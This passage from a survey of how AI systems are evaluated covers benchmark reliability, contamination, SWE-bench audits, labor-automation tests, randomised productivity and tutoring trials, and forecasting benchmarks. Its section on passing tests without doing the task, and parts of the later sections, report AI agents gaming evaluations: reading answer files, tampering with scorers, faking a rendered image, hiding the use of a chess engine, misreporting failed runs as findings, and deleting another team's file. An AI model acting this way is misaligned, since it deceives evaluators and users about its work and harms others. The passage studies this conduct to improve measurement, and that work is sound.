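*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures this kind of consistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

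To estimate it, the researchers ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that gets five of six right therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, on that question, although its ordinary accuracy is 83%. The family's score is the product of the results for the four variants.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. On the 16-answer measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the average would be 61%. The actual average is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

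Small differences in accuracy grow quickly on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers must be right. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. Longer reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

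These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a high average can hide inconsistency than that models are less reliable than people.

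### Construct validity

A consistent score on a large sample may still measure the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability that people say it measures. Ali gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that chose "A" in 81% of its replies to multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was good when the right answer was at "A" and worse than random guessing when it was anywhere else, so its score depends partly on where the test's makers put the right answers. One remedy is to ask each question four times, moving the options round, and give credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for some letters then succeeds, on average, at most once in 256 questions.

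*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with validity. A search of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 of them. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

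Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa). The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But only very large errors would change the finding that most benchmark papers don't report uncertainty.

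Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which concern whether success at a task shows the ability it is meant to test. For example, the American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three the model got wrong. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but weaker evidence about logical reasoning.

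Comparing scores across several tests also helps show what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two long-standing checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If mathematics scores matched spelling scores as closely as they matched each other, the tests would be measuring something more general than mathematics.

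### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a programming benchmark that uses software tests as its reference. Its tasks are real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

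Unlike an answer key, tests can accept solutions that nobody thought of. But the projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may reject others that work just as well. Tests can also be too lenient. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study on a set of basic programming problems and found that the earlier study's published code defined the tests but never ran them.

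OpenAI noticed that some SWE-bench tests rejected good solutions and that some issue reports were too vague. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. Companies soon began to quote scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, when they released models.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That gain is not much larger than the margin of error for the difference between two separate scores on 500 tasks, which is about five points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an investigation of the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

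They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One original repair had solved three problems in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

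The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% would already be near that limit, so the slowdown may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models. The engineers didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, where overly lenient tests would be most likely to go unnoticed.

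OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and they classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has retracted its recommendation.

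Some of these tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another quarter or so of all tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required. If no model could pass those, the best possible score would be about 75%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least about 35 of them. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code or seen the original fix in training.

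The 57-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. Broken tasks alone can't explain it either, since the same ones were there at the start. Much of it is probably real improvement in programming, but the scores don't show how much. They also don't show that a model can handle 80% of similar requests, and they are a poor way to choose between two leading models.

### Detecting contamination and estimating its effect

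Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites. The most direct way to detect it is to see what a model can recite. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task, the original fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked the worst cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

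All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, produced the exact rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced. OpenAI found fewer and less serious cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

Benchmark makers can help keep their files out of training data by adding a *canary string*, a piece of text that appears nowhere else. Developers can search for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably seen the files. But contamination can also be less direct. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers spend years trying to raise the same score, they end up choosing methods that suit that test, even if no model ever sees the answers.

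None of these checks measures how many points contamination adds to a score. A model may recite a fix that it could have written anyway, or benefit from one that it can't recite. Success on tasks that should be nearly impossible gives one clue, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these on SWE-bench Verified. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, a rough indication of how much outside knowledge could add, although some of the successes may have been good guesses.

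A more general method is to write new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 90% on 500 old questions and 82% on 500 new ones. The eight-point drop has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions might be harder, so testers can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old questions were published. If that model's score drops by three points, contamination probably accounts for about five of the first model's eight. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores.

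Keeping questions private prevents much of the problem. Google DeepMind has released only 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see, and both SWE-bench audits depended on people reading the tasks and tests closely.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent with access to tools can also find the answer during the test. If a task comes from a public project, for example, the agent may be able to look up the original fix. NIST calls this *solution contamination*, because the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Agents can also tamper with the program that scores them.

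Cheating can raise benchmark scores a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 records of what they did. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. Some models searched for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

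Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from those two companies. Twenty-five scenarios are too few for the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% to mean much, but the gap between 1% and 63% is far too large to be chance.

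Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes shortcuts that harm someone else. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates therefore don't show how many points cheating adds to a model's score on other benchmarks.

Testers usually look for cheating by having people or models read the records, but both can miss it, so the UK's AI Security Institute treats its own figures as lower limits. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable. All five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked about it, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Detection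 is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others.

People also have to agree on what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model was asked to play chess as a test of "your ability". It used a chess program in all 20 attempts and didn't say so in its final reply. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as only the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model didn't use the program in any of five attempts, and lost every game. The original instructions were unclear enough that the model might have misunderstood them, though its failure to mention the program is harder to excuse.

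How often agents cheat also depends on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Testing agents alone could greatly understate how often they would cheat in a team.

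### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these problems, progress in AI would be hard to follow without benchmarks. Impressions of a new model depend on who tries it and what they ask. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, so results from last year can be compared with today's. Many faults also matter less when the gap between scores is large. Even with 30% of its tasks broken, SWE-Bench Pro can distinguish a model that passes 23% from one that passes 80%.

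Combining many benchmarks makes a comparison less dependent on any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single scale. Such a scale can use item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, by treating each benchmark as a single question. Fitting all the results together gives an estimate of each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if results from other models link their tests. This matters when comparing models over several years, because new benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy.

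Combining several benchmarks into one score reduces the effect of one bad test. If a model has results on ten equally weighted benchmarks and contamination adds ten points to one of them, its average rises by one point. But combining benchmarks doesn't remove errors that the tests share. If most of the tasks come from public websites, or a model cheats on many of the tests, the combined score will be too high.

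A single score also does not show how a model's abilities differ. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge but came ninth on Humanity's First Exam, where its weakest results were on visual tasks. A company that wants a model to read handwritten forms would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own forms than from either ranking.

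## Measuring results in real work

A company that has tested a model on its own forms knows how often the model reads them correctly, but its managers usually have other questions too. At a law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts, for example, the partners may ask whether a summary is good enough to send to a client, which they can judge by comparing it with the client's requirements. They may also ask whether it is better than what a junior lawyer would have written, which requires a lawyer's summary of the same contract. To find out whether the model helps the firm work faster or make fewer mistakes, they would have to compare the firm's results with what they would have been without it.

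A better AI output is not always more useful. An AI summary may be worse than a lawyer's and still save an hour because a lawyer can correct it in ten minutes, while an excellent summary may make no difference because nobody reads it.

### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, created from their own work. Each task has a request, any files it needs and the professional's finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the main results, each model did 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 gradings per model.

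The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity soon afterwards, but that the economic effects of AI remained muted.

Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. When Patwardhan's team asked other experts to look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better in 23% of ratings. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including 3% catastrophic, and acceptable but weaker than the professional's in most of the rest. The win rate counts a dull slide deck and a dangerous medical recommendation equally as losses. It also depends on graders who agreed with each other only 71% of the time and who could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, for example because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

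GDPval also gives the model everything it needs to know, which managers rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. No task in the test requires talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down.

### Acceptance by a client

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and product designs. Most came from freelancers who sold work they had already done. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the brief and the freelancer's version. They vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies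 the brief as well as the freelancer's does. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

They tried detailed rubrics first, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Software tests have a similar weakness. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

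The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 94% agreement when only 3% of projects pass. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably evaluators recognise the rare successes. However, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every project marked as a success to catch false ones.

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score that month as 16.1%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about 4.6 points, which is too small to explain the rise. But not all of the rise comes from better models. The newer agents also had better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft.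 Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount.

An automated judge would have overstated the progress. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to match human verdicts on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. The 3D model itself was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the file in the right program.

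The index leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, working in a team or waiting for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) criticize both this index and GDPval for using tasks so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

To test models on something closer to a whole job, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without help.

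In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats that as failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. The points the models met may also have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who missed that mistake would have been worse off than with no experiment.

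The November assessment covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This is strong evidence that a high index score doesn't mean a model can replace an Epoch researcher, but much weaker evidence about other workplaces. The tasks are few and come from one research institute. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Models will keep falling short on a test that drops tasks once models can do them.

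### What checking the work costs

An employer can use a model that often fails, provided someone checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

If an expert tries a model once, reviews its work and redoes the task when the work isn't good enough, the expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the expert's time to do the task alone and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. On GDPval, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The model works 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it makes the expert only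 12% faster. Trying a model once saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have made the expert slower.

The 360-minute figure may be too high, because it counts every draw or slightly weaker piece of work as useless. It may also be too low, because it leaves out the time lost to serious mistakes the reviewer misses.

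Reviewing only some of the work saves more time, if the model's confidence shows which pieces need review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on auditing hospital records, such as by deciding whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, counting the clinicians' corrections, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 96 fewer cases per 1,000. Like the GDPval estimate, this comparison is a calculation about how people would work with a model, and finding out what happens when they do requires a trial.

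### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Suppose a support team takes 40 minutes per customer request in December and 30 minutes in March, after getting an AI assistant in January. The assistant may not account for the whole ten-minute drop, because December may have been unusually busy and new staff may have learned the job by March. If colleagues without the assistant went from 40 minutes to 31 over the same period, the assistant probably saved only one minute per request.

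Comparing users with non-users over the same period doesn't solve the problem if people choose for themselves whether to use the tool. Those who choose it may already be faster workers, or may use it only for tasks that suit it.

A randomised trial removes these differences by choosing at random who gets the system, or which tasks they may use it for. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, including differences in things nobody thought to record. The difference between the groups' average results estimates the system's effect, and the usual margin of error accounts for the chance differences. Participants still know whether they have the system, so a trial should measure something that enthusiasm alone can't change, such as time recorded by a clock or the score on an exam marked by someone who doesn't know who had the system.

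Asking users whether the system helped them is much cheaper, but they see each task done only once. To judge the time saved, they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without the system.

### METR's trials with software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested such estimates in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for years. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

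A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but felt as if it had taken 80. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists and AI researchers had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time.

The slowdown applies to experienced people working on code they knew well, who may have had less to gain from help than newcomers. The gap between measured and perceived speed is probably the more lasting result. It shows that even people who do a task for a living can think they are working faster when they are working slower.

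METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI seemed most useful. METR decided to change the design, and concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but couldn't say by how much.

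Other trials will have this problem too. Once people value a tool, fewer of them will agree to work without it, and those who do agree are not typical.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. They measured effects in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between tests with different scales.

- In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in sessions led by their teachers. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. That would take an average pupil from the middle of the class to above 60% of it. The stronger pupils gained most.
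- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, pupils had Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used it.
- At a US university, 30 instructors took part in a trial of tutors built into their courses. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would take an average student from the middle to above only 36% of the class.

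The most obvious difference is how much the students used the tutor and who decided when to use it. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions. In Tennessee, pupils could ignore the tutor and mostly did, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering a tutor than of learning from one. If one pupil in ten used it and gained 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain would be only 0.026, too small for most trials to detect. A school considering buying a tutor needs to know the effect of offering it, but that effect can change if teachers build the tutor into lessons.

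Low use can't explain the lower grades at the university, since a tutor that students rarely open can't lower grades by much. Students there may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from doing themselves. A teacher in the room could prevent some of that. This is a guess, and the three trials can't confirm it because they also differ in the students' age, the subject and the country.

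Results also depend on what the students would have done without the tutor. Pupils in Tennessee already had a website with explanations and exercises, so the tutor had less to add than it would in a school with few materials. The outcomes also differ, since a mathematics test after eight weeks measures something narrower than a final grade, which may include homework, attendance and an instructor's own standards.

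None of the three results is a good estimate of "the effect of AI tutors". A trial that assigned some classes to teacher-led sessions and others to free access, in the same schools and with the same test, would show whether supervision makes the difference. It would also help if someone other than the tutor's maker ran the trial.

### Choosing the human baseline

Whether a system is better or worse than a person depends on which person it is compared with. GDPval uses professionals with many years in the job, and a model that loses to them might still beat the trainee who would really have done the work. The Remote Labor Index uses freelancers' successful projects, so it effectively compares the AI with a freelancer who never fails. If one in five freelance jobs goes wrong, a client who hires a person has only an 80% chance of getting acceptable work.

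For example, the choice can reverse a conclusion about driverless cars. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis works only on city streets and has 3 crashes per million miles. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Driverless fleet's crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, all roads | 2 | 50% higher |
| All drivers, the same city streets | 4 | 25% lower |
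| Sober, attentive drivers, the same city streets | 2.5 | 20% higher |

The national average is the wrong baseline because it includes long motorway journeys, which have few crashes per mile. Waymo's researchers therefore compare its driverless taxis with human drivers in the places where the taxis operate. Which of the other two rows to use depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary traffic with the taxis would make its streets safer should include drunk and distracted drivers, because they are part of that traffic. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a careful professional should use something closer to the last row.

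Crashes must also be counted in the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. A driverless car's sensors record every scrape, while many drivers never report one, so counting all recorded crashes makes the fleet look worse than it is. Injuries serious enough for the police to record are a fairer measure, but they are rarer. Deaths are too rare for most fleets to measure. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without one before its owners could be reasonably sure that its rate was lower than that of human drivers.

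### When the tested model has been replaced

Trials take months, and models may improve a lot in that time. When METR published its first trial in July 2025, newer models than the ones it had tested were already on sale. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in the following year. Someone choosing a coding tool in December 2026 would be wrong to cite the METR trial's 19% slowdown as evidence that AI tools waste time.

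But some findings from an old trial still apply to newer models. The pupils in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, and a better tutor would have the same problem. Users of a better model are also no better at judging how long a task would have taken without it. The alternatives to a trial keep their weaknesses too when the model changes. A before-and-after figure for this month's model may still show a gain where there was a loss, or the reverse.

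Trials can also be much quicker than the ones described here. If a company can't give everyone a new system at once, it can draw lots for who gets it first and use the people still waiting as the comparison group. It is faster still to choose at random which tasks are done with the system. If the time for a task typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, the company would need about 370 tasks with the system and 370 without to measure its effect to within ten percentage points. A hundred employees who each do four tasks a week would finish in two weeks, and the company could repeat the trial when it changes models.

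## Checking outputs when the truth is late, partial or unknown

A two-week trial works only if the results arrive within two weeks. Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until then, and a lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. An unsolved problem has no answer key. Testers can still check outputs in these cases, but they need a substitute for the missing truth, and the substitute can mislead them.

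### Scoring a forecast before the outcome

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of forecasting ability that uses only questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers. A new set of questions comes out every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people are already forecasting the same events. A program generates the rest from data such as share prices or the number of protests in a country, and each of these requires forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

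A market question can stay open for years. Until it resolves, the benchmark's penalty is the squared difference between the model's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. If the model's forecast is 30% and the crowd's is 40%, the provisional penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. Once the outcome is known, the benchmark switches to the ordinary Brier penalty, which is 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't.

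This works well if the crowd is right. A forecaster's expected Brier penalty is the squared distance between their forecast and the true probability, plus a term that is the same for everyone. So if the crowd's 40% is the true probability, ranking forecasters by provisional penalty gives the same order as ranking them by expected final penalty.

If the crowd is wrong, a more accurate forecaster can get a worse provisional score than someone who copies the crowd. Suppose an event is 90% likely but the crowd's forecast is 40%. A forecaster who states 90% gets a provisional penalty of 0.25, while one who copies the crowd gets zero. If the event then happens, the first forecaster's final penalty is 0.01 and the second's is 0.36. Karger and colleagues point out that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears, so this distortion should shrink with time.

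### When a quick proxy misleads

Before a question resolves, a tester can use the crowd's forecast as a proxy for the outcome, since the two usually agree. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), shows how this proxy can fail. On 57 market questions that have since resolved, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.083, where lower is better. The market price on the day the forecasts were due scored 0.100. A tester who used that price as the reference would have given a perfect score to anyone who copied it and penalized the superforecasters for disagreements that made them more accurate on average. With so few questions, the size of their advantage is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035).

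Medicine has a more serious example. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

A proxy can predict the outcome well and still be a bad target. Suppose pupils who finish more exercises do better in their exams, so a company chooses between versions of an AI tutor by counting finished exercises. A version that nearly gives away the answers will score highest, and its pupils may learn less. To catch this, the company could follow some pupils of each version through to the exam and check whether the version with more finished exercises also has better exam results. A correlation between exercises and results among pupils of a single version wouldn't show that.

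### How test questions leak their answers

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers *backtest* instead. They pick a past date and ask a model to forecast later events whose outcomes are now known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

The choice of questions can sometimes reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 collects questions from 2021 that have since resolved, including whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A model given the date of the test can infer this. Paleka and colleagues found that, for similar reasons, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting.

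Search engines leak answers too. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to the first nine months of 2024, returned a page supposedly dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when pages are correctly dated, their ranking can hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, probably because today's search engines rank pages by what later became important. A model may also find human forecasts on the same question, so matching the forecasters' accuracy may only show that it can copy them.

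*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) restricts agents to an archive of information published before the forecast date. This stops them from finding the outcome by searching, but a model may still have learned about the event in training. Companies' published training cut-off dates are only a rough guide, and Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from at least a few months after the cut-off, or only events after the model's release.

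Live tests avoid these leaks but can still reward gambling, because the forecasts with the best expected Brier score don't always have the best chance of ranking first. Suppose every question in a test depends on one evenly balanced election. A calibrated forecaster answers 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has an expected score of 0.5, which is twice as bad, but has an even chance of scoring zero and coming first.

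### AI systems and superforecasters

In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for current information and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

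The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered different questions. To compare them, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas:

$$\text{adjusted} = \text{Brier} - \gamma + \bar\gamma \qquad \text{index} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted}})$$

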